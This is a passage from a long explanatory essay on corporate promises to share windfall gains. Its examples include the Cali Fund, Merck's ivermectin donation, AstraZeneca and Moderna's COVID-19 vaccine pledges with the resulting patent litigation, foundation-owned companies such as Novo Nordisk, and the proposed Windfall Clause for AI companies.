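Cintra has a point about charging companies on all their revenue. That charge covers products that involved no sequence data, as well as drugs for which a company might have consulted thousands of sequences and found most of them useless. But if the charge applied only to products that used the data, somebody would have to decide which products those were, and the company holds nearly all of the evidence. If Dora could show that only a tenth of her sales depended on sequence data, her bill under the revenue formula would fall by nine-tenths.

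Governments had still not settled this when they met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 for COP17. Near the end of the talks, the conference's president asked ministers in a letter, *Ministerial Consultation*, whether companies should count all their revenue or be allowed to count only the part that comes from using the data. The president also asked whether the fund should start operating at once or wait for better rules.

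The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the 1 percent and 0.1 percent rates but still called them indicative, although the founding decision had said this meeting would establish them. It proposed issuing certificates on a transitional basis, setting up a working group and inviting views on what "direct and indirect use" means. Under the draft, the fund could distribute money before the next conference only if contributions reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Contributions from three drug companies of the size described above would meet that threshold.

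Countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), and will next meet in Quito in 2028. Until then, a finance director has a decent reason to delay payment, because the amount owed may fall if the rules change and nobody will collect it in the meantime.

The public databases make collection even harder. The fund's website shows who has paid, but outsiders can't easily tell who should have, because anyone can download a sequence without saying what it is for. In the Human Genome Project, a laboratory that held back its data was conspicuous and risked its next grant, whereas a company that ignores the Cali Fund keeps the same free access as one that pays. Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure based on what it has collected, and she may be right, because governments could still pass laws. The $7,085 isn't evidence of whether companies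 keep promises of this kind, since almost none of these companies made one.

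## Promises about patents, prices and access to medicines

The Cali Fund asks companies for money. Companies have also promised to share inventions directly, by letting others use them or by supplying the product cheaply or free. Such a promise can be worth far more than 1 percent of profit. A patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention for about twenty years, and the owner of a patented drug can often charge many times what the drug costs to make.

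| Promise | What the recipient gets | What the company keeps | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to enforce patents | Use of the invention without a fee or a lawsuit | The patents, and the know-how needed to use them | Anyone the promise describes, though often only until the company withdraws it |
| To license on fair terms | Use of the invention for a reasonable fee | The fee, and a say in what is reasonable | Manufacturers, if the company made the promise in a form they can enforce |
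| To sell at cost | The product without a markup | Control over how much it makes and how it counts costs | Buyers whose purchase contracts include the promise |
| To donate without limit | The product, free | The factories and the recipe | Patients in practice, but usually nobody in court |

The promises about patents and licenses are both *patent pledges*, and they help only people who can make the product themselves. A rural clinic cannot manufacture drugs, so it needs either a promise about the price or a gift of the drug.

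### Merck's gift for as long as needed

River blindness affects people who live near fast-flowing rivers, mostly in Africa. Blackflies that breed there transmit a parasitic worm whose larvae spread through the skin and eyes, causing severe itching and eventually blindness. In the 1970s, scientists at Merck developed a drug called ivermectin from a soil bacterium found in Japan. Merck began selling it for livestock in 1981, and it became the world's best-selling animal drug. Also in 1981, Merck researcher Mohammed Aziz began testing it on patients in Senegal. A single dose cleared most of the larvae from their skin.

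The people who needed ivermectin could not pay for it, and Merck failed to find a government or international agency that would. Some of its managers feared that giving the drug away would set a precedent and discourage companies from working on tropical diseases. In October 1987 the chief executive, Roy Vagelos, announced that Merck would donate as much of the drug as people with river blindness needed, for as long as they needed it.

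Merck had donated more than 4 billion treatments by 2022. In 1998 it extended the promise to a second disease, lymphatic filariasis, in African countries where it overlaps with river blindness. In 2013 Colombia became the first country to eliminate river blindness, and in 2025 Niger became the first in Africa.

No patient could have sued Merck for stopping, so the donation must have lasted for other reasons. The cost was low for a company of Merck's size. The tablets are cheap to make, the recipients would never have been paying customers, and sales to farmers had already paid for the research. Stopping would also have been conspicuous, because it would have cut off countries in the middle of treatment. The drug kills the larvae but not the adult worms, which can live for about 15 years, so a village that stops treatment early may get the disease back.

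The wording is open-ended, but the promise ends when the disease is gone. Health ministries apply for the drug and a committee of outside experts reviews the applications, so Merck doesn't decide alone how much people need.

Merck's promise is a poor model for sharing a windfall because the amount it must give depends on need rather than revenue. The company's cancer drug Keytruda brought in $25 billion in 2023, but this did not increase what Merck owed people with river blindness.

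### AstraZeneca and the end of the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Oxford agreed that AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, would develop and sell the COVID-19 vaccine that Oxford scientists had designed. AstraZeneca promised to supply the vaccine at no profit during the pandemic, and permanently in low- and middle-income countries.

What "at no profit" means depends on which costs the company counts. Suppose a company spends $300 million on developing a vaccine, $200 million on a factory, and $2 a dose on materials and labor, and then sells 100 million doses. A dose costs $2 if the company counts only materials and labor, $4 if it adds the factory, and $7 if it also adds development. If a government paid for the development, a price of $7 makes the public pay for it twice. A buyer can object only if its contract defines cost and lets it see the accounts.

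The prices that became public varied widely. In December 2020 a Belgian minister briefly posted online the European Union's vaccine prices, including €1.78 a dose for AstraZeneca's. A month later South Africa said it was paying $5.25 a dose to the Serum Institute of India, which made the same vaccine under license. South African officials said they had heard that richer countries paid less because those countries had invested in the vaccine's development. Production costs also differ between factories, so the price gap doesn't prove that anyone was making a profit.

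The promise also needed an end date. Oxford's guidance on licensing COVID-19 inventions had offered free licenses for the duration of the pandemic as defined by the World Health Organization (WHO). But AstraZeneca's agreement with Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, set the end of the pandemic period at July 1, 2021, the Financial Times reported in October 2020. The period could last longer only if AstraZeneca, "acting in good faith," considered that the pandemic was not over.

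AstraZeneca made no change in July 2021. On November 12, 2021, it announced that it would begin to take a modest profit on new orders, saying that COVID-19 was becoming a permanent disease like influenza. Two weeks later the WHO named a new variant, Omicron, which soon caused the largest wave of infections up to that point. The WHO did not end its global health emergency until May 2023, about 18 months after AstraZeneca's announcement.

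AstraZeneca kept the no-profit price for poorer countries and for orders it had already taken. It called its new prices affordable, but most of the contracts were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much prices rose. The company had little time to profit, because sales of the vaccine fell from about $4 billion in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2022 and nearly nothing in 2023, and it withdrew the vaccine in 2024. Pfizer, which hadn't promised a no-profit price, took in almost $37 billion from its vaccine in 2021.

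AstraZeneca therefore kept its promise during the period when keeping it was most expensive. An extra $5 on each of a billion doses would have brought in $5 billion. But the company had also given itself the power to decide when that period ended, and it declared the period over well before the WHO ended the emergency.

### Moderna's promise not to sue

Moderna, an American company that had never sold a product, was also developing a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. The vaccine used a molecule called messenger RNA (mRNA) to make cells produce a piece of the virus, so that the immune system would learn to recognize it. The US government had committed more than a billion dollars to the work, as Pfizer (2022) noted in a court filing.

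On October 8, 2020, Moderna pledged that "while the pandemic continues" it would not use its COVID-19 patents to stop manufacturers of vaccines "intended to combat the pandemic." It also offered to license its patents, on request, for use after the pandemic. Stephen Hoge, the company's president, explained in Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Won't Enforce Covid Vaccine Patents During Pandemic* (2020) that investors had begun to notice that Moderna's patents might cover other companies' vaccines.

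Critics immediately objected that the offer was too narrow. A factory that had never made an mRNA vaccine could not learn how from a patent, and Doctors Without Borders' *Moderna's decision to not enforce COVID-19 vaccine patents during pandemic isn't enough* (2020) argued that companies also needed to share know-how and technology.

Moderna sold more than $17 billion worth of its vaccine in 2021. On March 7, 2022, it published what it called an update to the pledge, saying it would never enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. In the rest of the world, it wrote, supply was "no longer a barrier to access," and it expected other companies to respect its patents or buy a license on "commercially reasonable terms."

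That August, Moderna sued Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, whose vaccine also used mRNA. Moderna did not ask for damages for anything they did before the update, so the argument over the pledge was mainly about the 14 months between March 7, 2022, and May 5, 2023, when the WHO ended the emergency.

### How the courts read the pledge

Pfizer and BioNTech replied that the pledge still protected them because the pandemic had not ended. In *No Take-Backs*, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2022) called Moderna's attempt to withdraw the pledge cynical and argued that it should fail, but the first court to decide the question disagreed.

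In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr. Justice Richards of the High Court of Justice rejected much of Moderna's reading of its own pledge. Moderna argued that the pledge had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech, which were already making a vaccine with what they believed was their own technology. The judge held that it covered anyone making vaccines to combat the pandemic. Moderna also argued that the pandemic ended in each country as vaccines became plentiful there, and so had ended in Britain by July 2021. The judge thought a reasonable reader would find a country-by-country pandemic a contradiction in terms.

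He did not fully accept the other side's date either. The pledge never mentioned the WHO's emergency, and a manufacturer could not use it to work out the day its production became illegal. If he had to choose, he preferred May 2023 to July 2021.

Moderna won anyway, because of the standard legal paragraph at the bottom of its announcement. American companies add such paragraphs to statements about the future because a 1995 law then protects them from some lawsuits by disappointed investors. In its paragraph, Moderna identified its stance on enforcing patents as a forward-looking statement, described such statements as "neither promises nor guarantees," and listed "will" among the words that mark them. Pfizer and BioNTech said that the paragraph was meant for investors, and that a pledge Moderna could drop at any time would remove no barrier, since nobody would build a factory relying on it.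 The judge replied that the pledge was still useful, because manufacturers could tell from it that Moderna would probably agree to a contract if they asked for one. Most people would have understood the announcement as offering much more than that.

Pfizer and BioNTech also argued that the pledge was a contract under Massachusetts law, but the judge found no offer, acceptance or consideration. They had admitted that they did not rely on the pledge when they made their vaccine, and they had never told Moderna that they were acting under it. They then argued that, under American federal law, Moderna had waived its rights. The judge held that a temporary promise not to sue was not a waiver, and that even if it had been, Moderna could retract it before anyone had materially changed position because of it. A small manufacturer that had built a factory because of the pledge would have had a stronger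 argument against retraction, though it might still have lost.

The pledge did have some legal effect. The judge held that Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent, without any contract, from October 8, 2020, until March 7, 2022, a 17-month period that included the main vaccination campaigns. But consent of this kind is revocable, and Moderna had revoked it. Contreras (2024) blamed boilerplate for the result in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*.

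A German court reached much the same result on March 5, 2025. It accepted that Moderna had rescinded its permission in March 2022, according to The Global Legal Post's *Covid-19 vaccine battle between Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech heats up*. MLex's *ModernaTX's Covid vaccine patent found infringed by Düsseldorf court* (2025) reports that the court held Pfizer and BioNTech liable for damages for infringement after March 8, 2022.

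Most of the later rulings concern whether Moderna's patents are valid, which matters because a pledge about an invalid patent gives away nothing. In Britain the main patent survived, and the UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in December 2025 (*BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others*). A Dutch court revoked the same patent in the Netherlands, and an appeal at the European Patent Office was due for hearing in September 2026, according to JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*. Moderna lost its case for a second patent at that office in January 2026. In the United States, the patent office's appeal board found all the challenged claims of two Moderna patents unpatentable. Noonan (2026) reports in *A return to normalcy* that this decision was under appeal in July 2026, and that no company in any of the COVID-19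 vaccine disputes has asked a court to stop a rival's production. The companies are fighting over money, so some of the restraint of 2020 has survived.

CureVac, a German company that BioNTech bought in December 2025, sued Moderna in 2026 over ten mRNA patents. In its defense, Moderna is now the one complaining of a broken promise not to assert patents, according to ip fray's *Moderna calls itself the "true innovator"* (2026).

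### An irrevocable promise that nobody used

Unlike Moderna's pledge, pledges to the Eco-Patent Commons were permanent. IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony launched the commons in January 2008 to spread technology that helps the environment. A company could join for free by irrevocably promising not to enforce at least one patent against anyone who used it for an environmental benefit. The company could still enforce the patent against outsiders who sued it over any patent, and against fellow members who sued it over an environmental one. Thirteen companies eventually pledged 248 patents, covering 94 inventions.

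Contreras and the economists Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers examined whether anyone used the donated patents. Nobody had kept track, because the organizers thought that asking users to register would deter them. The researchers counted *citations*, which are a later patent's references to earlier related ones. They matched the donated patents with others from the same patent offices, years and technical fields, and compared the two groups before and after the donation. If free access had spread the technology, citations to the donated patents should have risen relative to the others.

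Citations did not rise after the donation. The donated inventions had fewer citations than the matched ones from the start, and the researchers could not confidently detect any effect of the donation, except perhaps a slight further decline. By 2017 each donated invention had about 15 citations on average, compared with 29 for the matched ones. The researchers also wrote to inventors whose patents cited a donated one. Only ten answered, and none of them knew that the patent was in the commons, although all ten worked for companies that belonged to it.

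Citations miss anyone who used an invention without patenting something new, and ten inventors is a tiny sample. But interviews with seven of the member companies gave little reason to think there were many such users. At least three interviewees did not know that the commons had closed more than a year earlier.

The members had mostly chosen patents that didn't matter to their business. IBM gave one for recyclable cardboard packaging, and Pitney Bowes gave one for a scale that is less easily broken by overloading. The organizers hoped to help developing countries, but the companies had no patents in any low-income country, so manufacturers there were already free to copy the inventions. The manufacturers lacked someone to explain how the technology worked, and Doctors Without Borders had found the same thing missing from Moderna's pledge.

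The promises were irrevocable, so they stayed in force after the commons closed in 2016. By July 2017 about four-fifths of the inventions no longer had an active main patent, often because the owner had stopped paying the renewal fees.

### Tesla's definition of good faith

On June 12, 2014, Elon Musk announced on Tesla's blog that his electric car company would not start patent lawsuits against "anyone who, in good faith, wants to use our technology." He wrote that Tesla's real competition was the huge number of gasoline cars, not the small number of electric ones. Tesla could also gain from being copied, because more electric cars would mean more chargers and suppliers.

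The blog post did not define "good faith." Tesla later published a fuller pledge, which it describes as irrevocable and legally binding, with a demanding definition. A company loses protection if it asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, including a trademark or a copyright. It also loses protection if it sues anyone else over a patent on electric vehicle technology, challenges a Tesla patent, or sells a knockoff of a Tesla product.

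A large carmaker with thousands of patents would give up a great deal by accepting the terms of Tesla's pledge, while a start-up with no patents would give up almost nothing. If the carmaker built a million cars with a Tesla invention and then sued a third company for copying its battery, it would no longer be acting in good faith by Tesla's definition. Tesla could then seek damages for the million cars already sold, because it calls the pledge a standstill and keeps its claims for past infringement.

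Tesla wrote down its definition of "good faith", so a company can check in advance whether it qualifies. AstraZeneca used "good faith" to refer to its own opinion, and Moderna did not define "pandemic". All three companies drafted the conditions that would end their promises, and when a word was vague, the company was the first to interpret it. Anyone who disagreed had to go to court and rely on whatever rights the promise had given them.

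### How technical standards make "reasonable" enforceable

A vaguely worded promise does less harm when someone else can enforce it. Phones and computers from different companies work together because they follow common technical standards, such as Wi-Fi. A standard may use thousands of patented inventions. Once every manufacturer has adopted it, the owner of a single essential patent could demand a very high fee, because they can't avoid using the invention.

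The organizations that write standards therefore ask patent owners to promise in advance that they will license their essential patents on *fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory* (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, the engineers can try to design the standard around its patent. In return for the promise, the owner gets the chance to collect a fee on every device that follows the standard. That exchange makes the promise look much more like a contract than Moderna's announcement did.

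Motorola had made such promises about its patents on Wi-Fi and a video format. In October 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of each product that used them. On a $200 Xbox game console, that is $4.50 for the Wi-Fi patents alone. Microsoft sued for breach of contract, although Motorola had made its promises to the standards organizations, not to Microsoft. Judge James Robart ruled in Seattle that Microsoft could enforce the promises as a *third-party beneficiary*, a party that didn't sign a contract but was meant to benefit from it.

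The word "reasonable" is no more precise than "pandemic," so the judge had to hold a trial to determine a reasonable fee. He looked at what companies had paid for comparable patents and how much Motorola's patents contributed to the standards. In 2013 he set the fee for the Wi-Fi patents at about three and a half cents per Xbox. A jury then awarded Microsoft $14.5 million because Motorola had broken its promise, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

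## Companies owned by charitable foundations

Microsoft had to go to trial to establish what Motorola's promise of a reasonable fee meant. A founder can avoid most such disputes by giving the company itself to charity. In a *foundation-owned company*, the controlling owner is a foundation, often a charitable one. Like a charity that received Ana's shares in the first week, the foundation gets its part of any gain as an owner, and no one has to make a further gift.

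An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on dividends. Many foundation-owned companies issue two classes of share, one with far more votes than the other. The foundation keeps the shares with more votes, and the company raises money by selling the others. The company's directors decide how much profit to pay out as dividends, and the foundation's board decides how much to give away in grants. Since the foundation also elects the directors, whoever appoints the foundation's board has much influence over both decisions, and often the board appoints its own successors.

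### A patent meant to prevent a monopoly

The clearest case of a windfall at such a company is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Its history begins with a patent meant to prevent a monopoly. In 1922 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that insulin could keep people with diabetes alive. Many doctors thought it unethical to patent a medicine, and Frederick Banting, one of the discoverers, at first refused to put his name on the application. But if the researchers didn't patent insulin, somebody else might. According to the University of Toronto's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, they told the head of the university that if it held a patent "no one could secure a profitable monopoly," and they assigned it their rights for one dollar.

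*Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) describes how the university licensed its patent to several manufacturers, tested their batches, approved their advertising and charged a 5 percent royalty that helped pay for research. If the university and a manufacturer disagreed about the price, three auditors set it, and the manufacturer had to accept their figure or give up the license.

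Eli Lilly, an American drug company with an exclusive license for the first year, improved the process and applied for its own, broader patent without telling the university. Under pressure, Lilly gave the patent to the university but asked that all future licensees share their improvements too, and the university agreed. Lilly accepted the university's testing until 1942, when it pointed out that the basic patents had expired and began sending its samples only to the American government's laboratory.

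### Krogh's permission to make insulin

August Krogh, a Danish physiologist with a Nobel Prize, was touring the United States in 1922. His wife Marie, a doctor with diabetes, persuaded him to visit Toronto, and he came home on December 12 with a letter allowing him to make insulin for the Nordic countries. Within about a week, the physician Hans Christian Hagedorn had produced an active insulin preparation in his villa, according to Ugeskriftet (2013), a Danish medical journal. Krogh and Hagedorn founded Nordisk Insulinlaboratorium with August Kongsted, a pharmacist who paid for the work.

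The three agreed to use the profit for scientific and humanitarian purposes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's official history, *It all started with a journey*, describes this as fully consistent with Krogh's agreement with Toronto. But Toronto had much less power in Denmark than in America, because Danish law did not allow insulin to be patented. The university could offer Krogh its knowledge, and it arranged for him to register the trade name (Macleod, 1923, *Letter to Professor August Krogh 16/03/1923*).

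The limits of this arrangement soon became clear. In 1924 Hagedorn fired the chemist Thorvald Pedersen, whose brother Harald resigned from Krogh's workshop in sympathy. The brothers started a rival company, Novo, which made no comparable commitment about its profits. They did not create a foundation until 1951, mainly to secure the company's future, and it began giving grants regularly only in the early 1960s. The Novo and Nordisk foundations merged in 1989, followed by their companies, so the Novo Nordisk Foundation has its origins in both a promise to share profits and a plan to protect a business.

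### Who controls Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares. These carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same face value, which trade on the stock exchange. In November 2024 Novo Holdings had 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77 percent of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Novo Holdings receives 28 of every 100 kroner the company pays in dividends, but it can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

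The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* forbid it to sell the A shares. It can give up control only in a transaction such as a merger or an issue of new shares. Two-thirds of its board must agree that the business needs this to remain competitive, and the Danish authorities must consent. The board elects its own successors, though employees choose some additional members. The foundation's first official purpose, ahead of charitable giving, is to provide "a stable basis" for the companies' commercial and research activities.

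### The windfall from weight-loss drugs

The diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy, which share an active ingredient, made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe for a time. Its yearly profit rose from about DKK 48 billion in 2021 to DKK 102 billion in 2025, but far less than that reached the foundation.

| DKK billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk's net profit | 101.0 | 102.4 |
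| Dividends to Novo Holdings from Novo Nordisk and its sister company | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Novo Holdings' gain from selling Novo Nordisk shares | 10.1 | 0 |
| Dividend from Novo Holdings to the foundation | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Grants awarded by the foundation, after adjustments | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| Novo Holdings' total assets at the end of the year | 1,060 | 694 |

The sister company, Novonesis, makes enzymes. In 2025 the foundation's dividend equaled about 6 percent of Novo Nordisk's profit, not much more than the share members of the Five Percent Club in Minneapolis gave away. The comparison is a little unfair, since the money Novo Holdings kept also belongs to the foundation and can pay for later grants.

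The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded grants of DKK 8.8 billion in 2021 and DKK 10.9 billion (about $1.7 billion) in 2025, before adjustments, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Grants averaged roughly DKK 7.5 billion in the two years after 2021. From 2021 to 2025, they rose by 24 percent while Novo Nordisk's profit more than doubled. The foundation's payouts rose faster, from DKK 4.8 billion to DKK 7.7 billion, because it pays many grants over several years.

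American foundations are required to pay out 5 percent of their assets each year. At that rate, the Novo Nordisk Foundation would have given DKK 53 billion in grants, based on Novo Holdings' assets at the end of 2024. This is more than six times what it awarded that year. To give that much, it would have needed much larger dividends or money from selling investments, and it couldn't sell the A shares.

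The foundation's ownership also did nothing to limit what patients paid. In 2024 a US Senate committee found that a month of Ozempic had a list price of $969 in the United States and $122 in Denmark. Toronto's licenses had given the university a way to challenge a manufacturer's price, but the foundation's articles contain no comparable provision.

### The share price falls and the board changes

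Eli Lilly, Toronto's first licensee, became Novo Nordisk's main competitor in weight-loss drugs and overtook it. Novo Nordisk's shares traded above DKK 1,000 in mid-2024, but the company paid an average of DKK 277 when it bought back shares in 2026. Novo Holdings (2026) reported that its assets fell by about a third in 2025. The loss of DKK 366 billion was more than thirty times that year's grants.

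The foundation could never have spent much of this wealth, because it could not sell the A shares. Grants even increased in 2025. Novo Holdings had spent 25 years building other investments, which were worth DKK 238 billion at the end of 2025 and had produced about half of its results over the past decade. But two-thirds of its assets were still shares in two companies, so a long decline at Novo Nordisk would eventually reduce the grants.

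The foundation used its control in the same year. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced, after discussions with the foundation's leaders, that it would replace its chief executive. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk until 2016, joined the company's board as an observer. In October several directors decided to leave because they disagreed about who should sit on the board. The foundation had enough votes to ensure that shareholders elected Sørensen chair of the company on November 14.

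The foundation acknowledges that holding both chairs goes against the group's governance principles, and it expects the arrangement to last no more than two or three years. At the end of 2025, only 40 percent of the directors elected by shareholders were independent. By the following spring, five out of eight were.

Stepping in when a company is struggling is part of an owner's job, but almost nobody could have stopped this owner from doing so. The other shareholders had too few votes, and grant recipients have none. Sørensen was also leading the committee that nominates members of the foundation's board, to which the foundation's chair answers. The Danish Business Authority supervises the foundation, but a regulator is better placed to catch a breach of the articles than a poor choice of chair.

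### Do the grants help the company?

The foundation often gives money in areas where Novo Nordisk does business. In 2025, the foundation awarded DKK 473 million to a clinical project on a type of heart failure linked to diabetes and obesity. In June 2026, it set aside another DKK 450 million for European researchers studying the link between metabolic and heart disease (Frovst, 2026, *Novo-ejer giver økonomisk hestesko til europæiske forskere*). Such grants can train scientists whom Novo Nordisk may hire and lead to discoveries it can use.

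They also address some of the world's most common causes of death, so a foundation with no drug company might well choose the same projects. Some of the foundation's money goes to causes that do little for drug sales, including DKK 10 billion over ten years for forests and natural areas in Denmark. It would be more revealing to know how readily the foundation pays for research that might hurt the company, such as trials of cheaper alternatives to its drugs.

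### Zeiss and Newman's Own

The physicist Ernst Abbe, a partner in Carl Zeiss's optical workshop in Jena, Germany, created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and soon transferred his share of the business to it. Its 1896 statute gave employees rights that were unusual at the time, including paid vacations and pensions, and limited the highest salaries to ten times the average worker's pay. Unlike the founders of Novo's foundation, Abbe decided in advance both how the business would treat its workers and who would receive its profits.

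East German authorities expropriated the Jena works in 1948, but the Carl Zeiss Foundation continued in West Germany. Since a reform in 2004, it has been the sole shareholder of Carl Zeiss AG and the glassmaker Schott AG, and it may not sell its shares. State science ministers help govern the foundation, which gives elected politicians a say they don't have at Novo.

For decades an American foundation could not have copied either arrangement. Congress worried that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies, so in 1969 it generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. A foundation that received more as a gift usually had five years to sell the excess, and the tax authorities could allow five more.

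This nearly forced the sale of Newman's Own, a food company. The actor Paul Newman started it in 1982, gave all its profit to charity, and left it to his foundation when he died in 2008. The foundation obtained the extra five years and was months from its deadline when Congress created an exception in February 2018. A foundation may now keep a company if it owns all the voting stock and did not buy it. The company must give all its operating profit to charity each year, apart from reasonable reserves, and the donor's family may not run it.

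The exception suits a company that needs little outside capital better than one that needs billions of dollars from investors. A foundation that held 28 percent of the capital and 77 percent of the votes, as Novo's does, would not qualify. The OpenAI Foundation also owns only part of its company, so it has to rely on other rules.

### How well foundation-owned companies perform

Foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies, including Carlsberg and Maersk, so researchers can compare them with companies that have ordinary owners. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has made such comparisons since the 1990s. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, planned over longer periods, and survived longer. They estimated that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies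 lasted 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of other companies.

That gap probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded. A takeover can also end a company's independence without the company having failed, and a foundation that isn't allowed to sell its company prevents takeovers.

The results on profitability are less dramatic and easier to believe. Thomsen and Caspar Rose reported in 2004 that listed Danish companies with foundation owners did at least as well as other listed Danish companies. This is surprising because a foundation's board members don't get rich when the company does well.

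To look for an explanation, Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann compared the performance of 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from company management. By that finding, one man chairing both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk is a bad sign. But poor performance could also reduce that separation, since a foundation may get more involved when its company is already in trouble, as Novo's did.

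### Hershey's trustees try to sell

In 1918 the American chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave most of his fortune to a trust for a school for orphans. In 2002 the trust held about 31 percent of the Hershey company's shares and 77 percent of its votes, almost the same proportions as Novo Holdings has in Novo Nordisk. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock. The state attorney general's office had encouraged the trustees to diversify, and that summer the public learned that the trustees were trying to sell the company.

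People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested because they feared for their jobs. The attorney general, who was running for governor, then won a temporary court order stopping the sale. In September the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, and most of them soon lost their seats. The legislature passed a law making a future sale harder.

In a 2008 study of the effect on the share price, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including more than $850 million for the trust. The children at the school, for whom the trust exists, bore the trust's share of the loss for the benefit of a town that was not a beneficiary. At their peak in 2023, the shares were worth about six times Wrigley's offer, but the trustees could not have known this would happen, and a diversified fund would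 also have grown.

Hershey's gift was irrevocable, and the school has been rich ever since. But he left it unclear whether the trust existed to support the school or to keep the company in town. Novo's articles avoid this ambiguity by putting the companies first. That protects the business, but it could one day lead the foundation to turn down a good price for the companies, leaving less money for grants.

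### Ben & Jerry's kept a board but sold the shares

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, tried to protect its social mission without a foundation as owner. When Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000, the merger contract created an independent board responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity. The board could choose its own successors and go to court. Unilever controlled the finances and, after consulting the board, appointed the chief executive.

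The arrangement worked with fairly little public conflict for two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee who would continue the sales. The independent board sued, failed to get an emergency order, and settled that December.

It sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking out about the war in Gaza. In March 2025 it accused Unilever of removing the chief executive, David Stever, over the brand's activism and without proper consultation. Unilever denied violating the agreement. Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost the independence Unilever had promised in the contract.

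In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had already said that the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, citing an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity. Later that month it introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which disqualified Mittal and other long-serving members. The owner was now deciding who could sit on the independent board that the founders had secured, even though that board had the power to sue the owner.

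## The Windfall Clause proposed for AI companies

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a contract for AI companies. Unlike the founders of Ben & Jerry's, who already had a buyer when they wrote their contract, AI companies would sign this one long before there was anything to divide. A company would bind itself to donate part of its profit in any year when that profit was very large relative to *gross world product* (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sketched the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with a threshold of perhaps a trillion dollars a year.

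O'Keefe and colleagues worried about a future in which AI does most of the work people now do and a few companies' shareholders receive most of the income. They thought this unlikely but not implausible. They defined a "windfall" as an annual profit of at least about 1 percent of gross world product, and they found no company in history that had reached that level.

### The formula

The clause works like an income tax with brackets. Each rate applies only to the pre-tax profit within its bracket.

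| Profit as a share of GWP | Share of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues call these rates illustrative. In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the profit.

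In a world economy of $120 trillion, close to today's, the same rates give the following amounts.

| Yearly profit | Donation | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |

Alphabet earned roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025, when gross world product was about $117 trillion. If it had signed the clause, it would have owed about $0.4 billion, or a quarter of 1 percent of its profit. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money that year and would have owed nothing. If the world economy didn't grow, Alphabet's profit would have to increase about sevenfold before the 20 percent rate applied to any of it.

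Any existing company would therefore pay less under the clause than under the pledge of 1 percent of profit that Dora, the software founder, might have made. The small early payments are meant to make it hard for a company that has paid for several years to argue later that it never intended the contract to be binding, and to give the people distributing the money practice before the sums grow.

Those people, whom O'Keefe and colleagues call distributors, would be the other party to the contract and could sue a company that didn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible versions: a fund run by experts in fields such as public health, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams using AI for the UN's development goals. For the expert fund, they borrow an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who wants charities to give an outside party a contractual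 right to sue their managers. Attorneys general can already sue, but they often have little reason to.

### What signing costs in advance

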